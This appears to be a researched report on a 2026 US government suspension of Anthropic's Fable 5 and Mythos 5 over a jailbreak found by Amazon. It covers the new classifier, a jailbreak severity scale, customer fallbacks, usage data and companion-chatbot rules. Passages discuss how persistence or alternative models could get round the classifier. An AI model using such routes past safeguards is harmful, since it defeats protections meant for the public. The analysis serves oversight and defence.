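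Other critics suspected that the administration was acting on a grudge. In February the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated when the export controls came. Sacks and a White House official denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners that month, which suggests that its concern was not confined to Anthropic. Bad relations may still have shaped the response. One source told Axios that the solution might be a change of attitude at Anthropic, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

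CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports an objection from Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush. He thought it inconsistent for the bureau to stop Fable while allowing sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chips help a country build its own models, which are much harder for the US to switch off than a model on an American server. That weakens one reply officials could make, that the two policies address different risks.

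### What Anthropic did to get the models back

Lutnick's letter of June 12 gave no reason for the restrictions, so Anthropic had to negotiate to learn the conditions for restoring the models. According to a US official cited by Axios, the company arrived in Washington wanting to show it had already fixed the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, decided its changes were not good enough. Anthropic made more changes, and agency heads approved them one by one.

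The main change was a new classifier trained to recognize the behavior described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases (CyberScoop reports 99.9%), and that in the rest the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, so outsiders cannot weigh this drawback against the benefit. The company said it would refine the classifier to reduce these mistakes.

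Anthropic also made several promises to the government:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, tell the government about them, and share the new safeguards for testing.
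- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for it.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The first promise closely resembles the voluntary framework in the executive order. On June 2, Anthropic could have declined to take part, but by the end of the month it had committed to early testing while two of its products depended on the government's approval. Just after the June 12 letter, one person told Axios that the export controls amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime". The executive order had disclaimed any mandatory license, but the Commerce Department still required one under a different law.

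### The jailbreak severity scale

The dispute had shown that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic therefore began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria. Anthropic has not published scores for Amazon's technique, but the public accounts suggest roughly how it would do:

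| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives even experts significant help beyond existing tools | Low, if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right |
| Breadth | One technique works for many different offensive tasks | Low by Anthropic's account, which calls it narrow |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes little skill or effort to turn into an attack | Unclear: the requests seem simple, but using the results may not be |
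| Discoverability | Someone can easily obtain the technique | Probably high: researchers found it within two days |

The first two criteria measure what an attacker gains, and the last two measure how soon that could cause harm. It is useful to score these separately because a trick that anyone can copy may still gain an attacker nothing. But the technique's mixed scores suggest that the scale would not have settled the argument on June 12. Anthropic's outline does not explain how to combine the four scores or how high a total would justify withdrawing a model. The capability score also depends on testing the technique against other models, and in June the two sides had only about a day to do that before the order.

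The scale could still have narrowed the disagreement. If officials had scored the technique high on capability gain, Anthropic could have asked which tasks they had in mind, and both sides could have run the same tests. Anthropic said that for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one criminals were using to devastate banks or power grids, it would begin deploying defenses as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also set up a program for researchers to report possible jailbreaks and was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

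### Whether the order made Fable 5 safer

The new classifier made one known technique much harder to use. A block rate of 99% still leaves room for persistence. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

In practice the chance is probably lower, because Anthropic monitors for misuse and can notice someone making the same blocked request over and over.

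The larger doubt is whether the classifier denies attackers much. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, which now receives the blocked requests, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5 and reproduce the same exploit code. Unless its own safeguards block the request, a user may get much the same help from it. A user could also turn to another model that passed the test. The classifier therefore adds real protection only if the technique could also have drawn out abilities that those models lack, and no one has published evidence that it could.

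According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with the order, which treated the old safeguards as a threat to national security. CAISI may have considered the safeguards strong overall but still wanted this gap closed, which would also explain why it rejected Anthropic's first changes.

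Anthropic would probably have dealt with the technique without an order. Stamos and colleagues wrote on June 14 that the company was already addressing the research, and it had planned from the start to fix Fable 5 jailbreaks as they appeared. But it had dismissed this one as minor, and the agencies pressed it to do more than it first wanted. The order most likely led to a stricter fix sooner, and to more blocked requests for ordinary programmers.

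The promises about early testing could matter more than the classifier because they apply to future models. But their value is uncertain, since the government had already helped test Fable's safeguards before launch and the Amazon technique still bypassed them. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, quoted in Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. If a company expects that reporting a flaw will get its product taken offline within a day, it has a reason to fix the flaw quietly, and the government would then learn less about the models it is most worried about.

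## What customers did while Fable 5 was unavailable

Most developers who lost Claude Fable 5 on the night of June 12 seem to have switched to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable public model, and got about as much done as before. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few companies depended on it. Security teams that used Mythos 5 found it harder to replace. Use of Chinese models rose sharply that month, but the suspension probably explains only a small part of the increase.

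### How the cut-off spread

Anthropic's status page announced the suspension at 8:50 p.m. Eastern time, according to a copy of the notice in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). This was about three and a half hours after the government's letter arrived, but the models kept working for another hour. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) could still use Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps at 9:01 p.m., and ran a script that sent the model a greeting through the API about once a minute. The 36th greeting got a reply just before 9:58 p.m., and the 37th failed at 9:59. Customers who saw the notice as soon as it was posted therefore had about 70 minutes to prepare.

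Willison's script received error code 404, "not found", with a message recommending Opus 4.8 and a link to Anthropic's statement. A person reading the message would know what to do, but software that checks only the code could not distinguish a government order from a misspelled model name. Code 451, the separate code for legal blocks, would have made that possible.

The newsletter The State of AI reports that running sessions stopped with errors and new requests went to a weaker model. This automatic switch probably happened only in Anthropic's own apps, since Willison's API request failed.

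Customers who bought access to Fable 5 through other companies lost it too. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to Claude through a service called Bedrock. At 9:26 p.m., AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of the notice. LLM Gateway, a routing service (or gateway) that connects customers to many companies' models through a single API, had offered Fable 5 both directly from Anthropic and through Bedrock, and it closed both routes.

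LLM Gateway's router skipped Fable 5 when choosing a model automatically, but requests that named the model got an error. LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* attributed the suspension to a "usage-policy matter" with Anthropic. Customers who read only that notice would not have known that a government was involved, and might have expected the two companies to resolve the matter themselves. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* was franker, citing the government's directive and saying that Vercel did not know if or when the model would return.

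The reseller APIYI (2026) bought Fable 5 through AWS, which put it one step further from Anthropic. It announced at 10:25 p.m. that it was pausing the model because AWS had. Its customers saw an error from Amazon's software, which had stopped after three failed attempts. If one of those customers ran a chatbot for a shop, the shop would have been four steps removed from Anthropic, which received the government's letter.

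Products that let users choose a model had less disruption. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, on June 12 and kept the other Claude models. GitLab, a competitor, still listed Fable 5 in the menu of a chat assistant after the model had stopped working, so everyone who selected it got an error. GitLab's incident report, *Duo* (2026), says this caused sustained errors in the services behind the chat. Users could switch to another model manually, and engineers ended the errors by removing Fable 5 from the product.

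Netlify, which hosts websites and runs an AI gateway, warned in *Claude Fable 5 now available in AI Gateway* (2026) that requests to the model would fail until access returned. According to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026), Netlify marked the incident as resolved on June 15, although Fable 5 stayed offline for another 16 days. Netlify may have meant that it had nothing left to fix on its side, but a customer relying on the status page could easily have thought the model was back.

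Some users who moved to Opus 4.8 that night may have had trouble there too. Anthropic reported elevated errors on it at 10:03 p.m., according to IsDown's log, four minutes after Willison lost access to Fable 5. A rush of users switching from Fable 5 could have caused the errors, but the log lists errors on Claude models on most days that week, so the timing may be a coincidence.

### Security teams that lost Mythos 5

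Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organizations earlier in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told the publication that many of these organizations were using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defenses. Security leaders wanted to do as much of this as possible before attackers learned to make full use of similar models.

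Opus 4.8 was probably a worse substitute for these teams than for ordinary programmers, because Mythos 5 had its greatest advantage in security work and had fewer safeguards that could block that work. The order named only the two new models, so some teams may have gone back to the earlier Mythos model that partners had used since April, though it is unclear whether Anthropic still offered it.

The approved American organizations got Mythos 5 back after two weeks, and the others waited longer. A team that had already found a flaw could still patch it during that time, but the search for new flaws would have slowed. No one seems to have published a count of the flaws that teams missed or found late, so the harm to security is unknown.

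Gloster also warned that a blunt restriction could "push workarounds into less transparent channels". For instance, an engineer under pressure to finish a review might paste confidential code into a model their company hasn't approved. The worry is reasonable, but there is no public evidence that this happened in June.

### Hua's study of 297 developers

The best evidence on ordinary programmers comes from *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026). On GitHub, a programmer proposes a change to a project by opening a "pull request", and someone with the right permissions "merges" it into the project's code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can add a line naming the model that helped. Hua used these lines to follow 297 developers who had named Fable 5 in at least one pull request during its first three days, and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and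 never named Fable 5.

During those three days, 82.3% of the first group's Claude-labelled pull requests named Fable 5. The share fell to 0.9% during the suspension, when 74.6% named Opus 4.8. In the two weeks after the suspension ended, Fable 5's share recovered only to 26.9%.

To see whether losing the model mattered, Hua measured how often a pull request was merged within seven days. The method is a version of difference-in-differences that also adjusts for lasting differences between developers. Write $\beta_1$ for how much higher the Fable 5 users' merge rate was in the three days before the suspension than during it, after subtracting the change in the comparison group. Write $\beta_3$ for the same difference in the two weeks after the model returned. The estimated effect of having access to Fable 5 is the average of the two:

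$$\frac{\beta_1 + \beta_3}{2} = 1.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

The 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +4.3, so the data are compatible with no effect, a small harm or a modest benefit. Hua also ran many variations, of which these are the most informative:

| What Hua estimated | Effect of Fable 5, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | +1.4 | −1.4 to +4.3 |
| Effect per pull request that used Fable 5 | +2.7 | −2.6 to +8.0 |
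| Merged within one hour instead of seven days | 0.0 | −5.8 to +5.8 |
| All the developers' pull requests, with or without a model name | +0.5 | −2.3 to +3.3 |
| The same, counting each developer equally | +3.6 | +0.1 to +7.1 |

The last row, which counts developers equally, is the only suspension check with a statistically significant result for merging. With so many checks, one could easily be significant by chance. But counting developers equally is sensible because a few very active people would otherwise dominate the result, so a small benefit for the typical developer remains possible.

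Early adopters may differ from other programmers, which would make the comparison misleading, but these two groups looked similar before Fable 5 came out. Among all their pull requests, 92.7% in the Fable 5 group and 91.5% in a sample of the comparison group were merged within a week. Hua also compared the weeks before the release with the suspension, two periods when neither group had Fable 5. The difference should have been about zero, but it was −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1. This is not significant but is larger than the main result, so an effect of one or two points would be hard to detect with these data.

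A more serious problem is that even a perfect model could have raised the merge rate by only 8.2 points, because the Fable 5 users' rate during the suspension was already 91.8%. A merge also doesn't mean that anyone else approved the code. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% of the accepted work themselves, and 90% had no approval from another account. The typical wait was under half an hour. A merge is therefore mainly evidence that the author considered the job done. If Opus 4.8's code needed more correction before merging or contained more hidden bugs, the merge rate might not reflect it.

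Fable 5 had also been available for only three days before the suspension, which was too short for anyone to come to depend on it. Many developers were probably just trying it out. Losing a model after a year, when a company has written all its instructions and tests around it, could be much more disruptive.

It is also impossible to tell from Claude labels who left Claude. Of the 253 developers in the Fable 5 group who opened pull requests during the suspension, only 84 opened any with a Claude label. The others might have used Claude without the label, moved to a competitor, or written the code themselves. The labelled share of the group's pull requests was 6.7% before Fable 5 came out, 16.5% while it was first available, and 6.7% again once it was gone. The simplest explanation for the rise and fall is that people used and credited Claude more than usual for a few days because they were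 excited about a new model.

The 26.9% figure for the return is also easy to misread as a sign that most users had given up on Fable 5. One developer's custom label, which did not name a model, accounts for over a quarter of the group's Claude-labelled pull requests in those two weeks. Among those that did name a model, about 41% named Fable 5:

26.9 ÷ (100 − 33.7) ≈ 0.41

Subscribers could also use only half of their weekly usage limit on Fable 5 after it returned. Anthropic first set this rule to end on July 7, and Willison recorded an extension to July 19, so it covered Hua's whole return period. The new classifier was blocking harmless coding requests more often, and Anthropic had released another model, Claude Sonnet 5, on June 30. Developers therefore had several reasons other than lost trust to use Fable 5 less.

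The number of pull requests followed a similar pattern to the merge rate. The Fable 5 group opened 4.8 per person per day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterward. Hua had no reliable comparison group for this measure, but a severe disruption would probably have caused a drop.

Hua also looked at five occasions in 2026 when developers voluntarily moved to a newer Claude model. Across 1,208 developers, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.2. The new models had scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test on which Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 10.8 points. Hua's explanation is that people mostly give these tools tasks the older model can already do. If so, a suspension most hurts the few people with harder tasks, and an average over everyone would hide the effect on them.

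Given these results, developers who could still use Opus 4.8 probably did not finish much less work. We cannot infer from them what would have happened if every Claude model had gone offline. These developers lost only the newest of several models, unlike the Italian programmers who lost access to OpenAI's only chatbot in 2023.

### The rise of Chinese models on OpenRouter

Use of Chinese models on OpenRouter more than doubled between the end of May and the last week of June, according to OpenRouter data in Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*. OpenRouter is a routing service that lets its more than 8 million users, mostly engineers, switch between more than 400 models. It measures use in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Chinese models handled 25 trillion tokens in the last week of June, 78% more than American models. The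 article argues that the suspension made American services look riskier and so led more companies to adopt Chinese ones.

Part of that growth would have happened anyway, because Chinese models were catching up long before June. Nikkei Asia also reports that they overtook American models several times after February. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found that Chinese models had more than half of the traffic it tracked by mid-April. Dirac's *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share*, which looked at open models rather than Chinese ones, found that a 60–40 split in favor of proprietary models in March had reversed by mid-June.

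Price was another reason to switch. Two leading Chinese models, GLM and Kimi, cost about a twentieth as much as Anthropic's latest models, according to Nikkei Asia. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase moved much of its work to them, and its chief executive wrote on June 27 that this and other measures had cut its AI spending nearly in half. Such savings would have been a good reason to switch even if Fable 5 had stayed online.

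The hardest effect to separate from the suspension is the launch of GLM-5.2 on June 16, four days after the order. Its maker, the Chinese company Z.ai, released it as an open-weight model for long programming tasks. A private study of OpenRouter's daily data, *Quantitative Analysis*, concludes that GLM was the main winner from Fable 5's absence. It reports these weekly shares of traffic:

| Week in June 2026 | Main event | Anthropic | GLM | Five Chinese vendors together |
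|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | Fable 5 not yet out | 19.1% | 0% | 66.8% |
| 9–15 | Fable 5 released and withdrawn | 20.7% | 0% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 | GLM-5.2 released | 17.7% | 4.7% | 67.2% |
| 23–29 | Suspension continues | 17.6% | 6.7% | 65.8% |

The zeros for GLM must be wrong, because according to the same analysis, the older GLM-5.1 was handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June. That is about 441 billion a week, or 1.8% of the first week's 24 trillion tokens. GLM's share therefore rose by about five points, not 6.7. The analysis also gets some dates wrong, placing the launch of GLM-5.2 one day after the ban.

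The last column adds up the shares of GLM, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent. Together, these companies had about two-thirds of the traffic both before Fable 5 came out and at the end of June, so GLM seems to have gained largely at the expense of other Chinese models. Chinese models handled many more tokens because the whole platform grew from about 24 trillion tokens a week to 32 trillion. Anthropic's traffic was also higher in the last week of June than before Fable 5 came out, at about 5.6 trillion tokens compared with 4.6 trillion.

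The daily figures also suggest that the launch of GLM-5.2, rather than the suspension, caused the rise in GLM's traffic. If people had rushed from Fable 5 to GLM, traffic should have jumped as soon as Fable 5 disappeared, but it stayed below its usual level on Saturday (42 billion tokens), Sunday (36 billion) and Monday (50 billion). It reached 262 billion on Tuesday, the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.2.

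Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 points from its peak, or about 1 trillion tokens a week at the end of June. Weekly traffic to Chinese models had grown by about 5 trillion tokens since the start of the month. By a rough calculation, even if every token Anthropic lost went to a Chinese model, the suspension would explain only about a fifth of that growth. The true figure could be higher if Fable 5 would otherwise have kept gaining users, or lower if some customers moved to OpenAI, whose share also rose. The suspension may also have brought GLM-5.2 more attention.

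Data from a second platform show why token counts can mislead. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models rose from 11% of its gateway's tokens in April to 29% in June, but accounted for less than 4% of spending. Anthropic's share of spending was 61%, down from 65% in May but in line with April. Customers seem to have used cheap models for large volumes of simple work and kept paying Anthropic for difficult work. Vercel also found that Fable 5 had received only 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8 in its first four days, so most of Anthropic's traffic there did not need to move.

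Customers of both platforms differ from most businesses because they can change models by editing a line of code. A bank with a yearlong contract and a security review cannot switch that easily. OpenRouter's data also classify models by origin, not by the customer's location, so they cannot support Nikkei Asia's headline about American firms in particular.

The press article *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and has since rebounded. In July, Anthropic released the cheaper Claude Opus 5, which gave many customers a new reason not to return to Fable 5. Businesses were soon spending more on Opus 5 than on Fable 5.

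### Planning for the next suspension

The research firms Forrester and Gartner both thought the immediate damage to companies was limited because Fable 5 had been released so recently. They advised companies to prepare to lose a model they had used for longer. Much of this preparation is worthwhile anyway, because ordinary failures are common. Pingoru's *Is Anthropic down?* counts 266 incidents at Anthropic in 12 months. They typically lasted five hours, and the longest was the 19-day suspension.

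A company first needs to know which models it uses. Forrester's *Total Recall* recommends listing every process whose code names a particular model. The list should include products from other suppliers, since the customer may not be able to see which models they use. Forrester suggests asking each supplier to list the models in its software and say whether it has a tested fallback. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* recommends then ranking the processes by how important they are, how much they do without human supervision, how easily someone can undo a mistake, and how much they depend on one model.

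The next step is to choose a fallback for each process and test it in advance. Gartner advises against simply accepting the provider's automatic replacement. A slightly weaker model might be fine for summarizing meetings but too unreliable for approving loans. If no other model is good enough, a person may take over, or the company may have to pause the work.

Routing software can automatically switch to another model when one is unavailable. *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026) gives an example for Vercel's service, in which the customer's code lists Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and the router tries them in that order. Because all three are Anthropic models, this setup is enough if Anthropic withdraws or restricts only Fable 5, but not if the whole company is offline or under an order.

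Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, goes too far in arguing that a fallback from the same company is no fallback at all because the same legal problem could affect it. Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout the suspension and was the replacement most of Hua's labelled users chose. It is also likely to behave more like Fable 5 than a competitor's model would. But on June 23 Anthropic had errors across several models and its API, according to The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026). A sensible list would therefore put another Anthropic model second and a different company's model third.

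Two hypothetical companies each use Fable 5 to read suppliers' invoices and enter the amounts into an accounting system. Each company processes 600 invoices an hour, day and night.

The first company has written the model's name into its code, with no fallback. At 9:59 p.m. on Friday, every request begins to fail. The software retries each one three times, without success. An engineer notices at 8 a.m. on Saturday, when 6,000 invoices are waiting. Changing the name to Opus 4.8 takes a minute, but no one knows how well Opus 4.8 reads these invoices. The engineer spends four hours testing it, and by noon the queue has reached 8,400.

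The second company has a list of three models, each of which its engineers tested on 1,000 old invoices before adding it. Fable 5 read 990 correctly, Opus 4.8 read 980, and a competitor's model read 960. The company decided to accept all three for small invoices, but to have a person check every invoice over $10,000 whenever a fallback is in use. When Fable 5 fails on Friday night, the router sends the same invoice to Opus 4.8. By noon on Saturday the company has processed all 8,400 invoices, with about 168 errors instead of the 84 it would have expected from Fable 5. If Opus 4.8 also fails for a while, the competitor's model takes over and makes a few more mistakes.

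Automatic switching works only if the router recognizes the error. A router that switches only when a model takes too long to answer would not respond to Anthropic's "not found" message, which came back within seconds. The company could check for this problem in advance by requesting a model that does not exist.

Invoices are easy to hand over to another model because each one is a separate task. An AI agent that has spent three hours moving a customer database is harder to replace, because another model would have to know what it has already done. The company can prepare by saving the agent's state outside the conversation after every step, including the goal, the finished steps, the changed files and any approvals from staff. It should also record every action with outside effects, because a replacement might otherwise repeat a payment.

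Contracts cannot prevent a suspension, but they can settle who pays for it. Gartner recommends checking them for promises about availability and for force majeure clauses, which excuse a company from its duties when something beyond its control happens. Most contracts were not written with a government suspension in mind. A provider cannot promise to keep a model running against a government order, and Forrester points out that the law may even forbid it from warning customers. But a customer could negotiate a refund for unused credit, a right to end the contract early, or a promise from a software supplier to maintain a second model.

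A company gets the most protection by running an open-weight model on its own machines, since no provider can withdraw it. But the company has to pay for hardware and maintenance staff, and the model may be weaker than the best commercial ones. For many companies, it makes more sense to use such a model only for a few essential tasks.

### Whether to move to a foreign provider

After the suspension, some companies considered leaving American providers altogether. Forrester calls this instinct "understandable and wrong". European and Chinese governments may also impose export controls on their providers or demand access to data. An American company that moves to a Chinese provider also runs a more direct risk of a foreign state seeing its information. Forrester sees the mistake as depending on a single provider, wherever it is based.

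This is a good argument against replacing one provider with another, but a weak one against adding a foreign provider as a backup. Suppose that the American and the foreign government each have a 5% chance of suspending a company's chosen model in a given year, and that their decisions are independent. Moving abroad leaves the company with the same 5% risk. Using both reduces the chance of losing both in the same year to 0.25%:

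0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

The real figure would be higher, since a trade dispute could lead both governments to impose restrictions at once, but it would still be well below 5%. Forrester itself recommends exploring providers in other regions as backups.

The argument also works less well for companies outside the United States. The June order targeted foreign nationals, and the government later approved American organizations first. A French company may reasonably think its own government is less likely to cut it off, and it could challenge a French order in French courts. It would still not be fully independent, because its French provider might rely on American chips or cloud services. Forrester makes a similar point about computing infrastructure and energy.

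Open-weight models weaken the argument further. A company that has downloaded GLM-5.2 can keep running it on its own servers without sending data to China, whatever the Chinese government or Z.ai does. But Nikkei Asia notes that Chinese companies may stop releasing future versions, so the company cannot count on getting them. Its own government could also restrict the model, as the United States did with DeepSeek on federal civilian systems.

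## Companion chatbots: Replika in 2023 and China's rules of July 2026

Developers who lost Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8 because they mostly wanted working code, but people who use companion chatbots usually want a particular character they have a history with. That character comes from a model, a personality description and a record of past conversations, and a rival service starts with none of these. Users may be able to copy the description and the record, but a different model will still respond differently. Some people therefore grieve when they lose a companion, even if other chatbots are available.

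Italy's order against Replika in 2023 and China's rules of July 2026 both led to such losses. In both cases, the loudest complaints were about a change the government had not demanded.

### Italy's order against Replika

Replika, made by the US company Luka, lets users set up a virtual friend, romantic partner or mentor. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), which its president signed eight weeks before the ChatGPT order, responded to press reports of tests in which the chatbot gave children unsuitable replies. The Garante found that the sign-up page asked only for a name, an email address and a gender. Replika did not block users even when they said they were underage. The app stores rated it for people over 17, but Luka's terms allowed teenagers to use it from age 13 with a parent's permission. Luka also advertised Replika as a way to improve mood and calm anxiety, which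 the Garante thought could increase the risks to emotionally fragile people.

The legal grounds for the order concerned data. Luka's privacy policy did not explain how it used children's data, and Luka could not rely on a contract with children as the legal basis for using it, because minors in Italy cannot make contracts of this kind. The order covered every user in Italy, partly because Luka had no way to tell adults from children. Three years later, Anthropic had a similar problem telling users apart by nationality.

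Luka blocked its app and website in Italy. On March 31 it asked the Garante to lift the order, reporting that it now had an age gate and a "cooling-off period" to stop a rejected child from immediately entering a different date of birth. The Garante held a hearing two months later and on June 22 agreed to suspend the order on six conditions. These were the age gate, the cooling-off period, a new privacy notice, easier ways for users to exercise their data rights, a plan to keep out under-18s, and a plan to let users report bad replies.

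Luka said on July 14 that it had met all six but still described Replika's return to Italy as a future event, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). Italian adults therefore went without their companions for more than five months, compared with four weeks for ChatGPT.

### The removal of erotic role-play

In early February 2023 Luka also removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users worldwide. Companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes the removal as a response to the Italian order.

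The order did not require the removal. It applied only to people in Italy, and Luka could comply by blocking access from there, so changing the chatbot for Americans did nothing to satisfy it. Luka did not comment on the order or the removal at the time, according to Startup Daily.

Apart from the timing, the best evidence for a link is Luka's letter of March 31, which lists a limit on sexual conversations among the company's responses to the order. Only people who were already users on February 1 could still have these conversations. But this limit was a later compromise, as Luka had first removed the feature for everyone and then restored it to longer-standing users on March 24. Luka was also trying to get the order lifted, so it had a reason to present any tightening as a response to the Garante.

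The order probably prompted or hastened the removal, but it does not explain why Luka applied the change worldwide without warning its users. Luka may have worried that other regulators would follow Italy.

### How Replika users reacted

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people made on Reddit forums about Replika in January and February 2023. They used software to classify the mood of each post, then compared posts from before and after February 3, the date they used for the removal.

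| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with terms linked to mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of negative posts rose from about 25% to 38%. To check whether the rise was seasonal, the researchers compared it with the same weeks of 2022. The negative share rose by 12 percentage points more in 2023. They also read 100 of the posts that the software had classed as sad. In 60, users linked their sadness to changes in their Replika, and in 40 they described losing it altogether.

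The study is good evidence that many forum members were upset, and that they were mourning a companion as well as complaining about a product. It is weaker evidence for the "deteriorated mental health" mentioned in its summary. The search for mental health terms found only 63 of 9,721 posts, and it counted posts rather than people. Forum members are probably more attached to their companions than most of Replika's 2.5 million users, and unhappy people have more reason to post. The data also end before Luka restored the feature, so they can't show whether users recovered.

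Surveys by the same team suggest why the reaction was so strong. In one, 101 users recruited on Reddit reported feeling closer to Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. In another, 120 users imagined losing various things forever and rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn each one. A pet scored 75, Replika 64 and a favorite brand 47. They expected to be about as disappointed by losing their favorite app as by losing Replika, so the grief seems to be more than annoyance at losing a useful product.

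Two experiments then asked users of various companion apps to imagine an update. The first had 320 participants and the second had 302:

| Experiment | Imagined update | Average mourning score |
|---|---|---|
| First | Companion stays the same | 8 |
| First | Companion turns cold | 51 |
| First | Companion turns cold, but users can restore the old version | 39 |
| Second | Companion stays the same | 14 |
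| Second | Companion understands language better | 21 |
| Second | Companion can talk to, and love, many more users at once | 40 |

The option to restore the old version reduced mourning by 12 points (0.44 standard deviations), a moderate effect, but still left users much sadder than if nothing had changed. The second experiment is more relevant to replacements, because even an improvement in language skills caused a little mourning. Offering users a better model in place of a lost companion may therefore not console them. Participants were only imagining these changes, though, and people often misjudge how they will feel.

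A smaller study collected written accounts from 29 people who used Replika as a romantic partner. Some described breakdowns after their companions changed. The Debrief's *She was and is pregnant with my babies* reports that the participants were aged 16 to 72, so at least one was a minor, which supports the Garante's original worry.

### The fine

The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. It concluded that the violations it had alleged in 2023 had occurred, according to *AI*, a news item from the European Data Protection Board. In its press release *AI*, the Garante also announced a separate inquiry into how Luka trained Replika's model.

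Luka had argued that it had an office in the Netherlands, which would have made the Dutch authority responsible for the case. The Garante rejected this argument because Luka gave neither the name nor the address of a Dutch company. A Rome court later annulled OpenAI's fine on a similar point, but OpenAI did have a recognized subsidiary in Ireland. The Garante's page for the Luka decision mentions a pending appeal.

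### What China's rules require

On April 10, 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies published interim measures on "human-like interaction services". The measures took effect on July 15. They apply to a whole class of services rather than to one company, and they do not require any company to close.

The measures cover services that "simulate the personality traits, thinking patterns, and communication styles of natural persons" to provide emotional support or companionship, as translated in IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. The emotional interaction must be ongoing. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research are exempt if they do not involve such interaction.

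The most disputed duty is a ban on encouraging dependence. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026), a report published by the state news agency Xinhua, gives the Chinese wording, which in English bans "excessively pandering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, harming users' real relationships". The Chinese sentence has only a comma before the part about relationships, so it is unclear whether a service must both create dependence and harm relationships to break the rule. The difference matters for an adult who relies on a companion chatbot every evening but also has close friends.

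The law firm Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the other main duties:

- Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and need a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14.
- They may not design a service to replace real social interaction or control users' psychology.
- They must remind users that they are talking to an AI, and display a reminder about usage time for every two hours of continuous use.
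- If a user seems likely to attempt suicide, they must step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.
- They must let users copy and delete their chat histories.
- They must tell users in advance before ending a service or, if that is impossible, promptly publish a notice.
- They must carry out a safety assessment before launch, and another when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

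The measures set fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious violations and up to 200,000 yuan if a violation harms someone's life or health, although other laws may carry heavier penalties. For a company as large as ByteDance, the greater threat is that officials can also order it to stop providing the service.

### What the companies removed

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance all removed the feature that let users create custom characters inside their general chatbots:

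| Company | Chatbot | Told users | Ended the feature | Offered a transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Yuanbao | Unclear | June 30 | Unclear |
| Alibaba | Qwen | July 4 | July 15 | Apparently not |
| ByteDance | Doubao | July 4 | July 15 | Yes, until October 15 |

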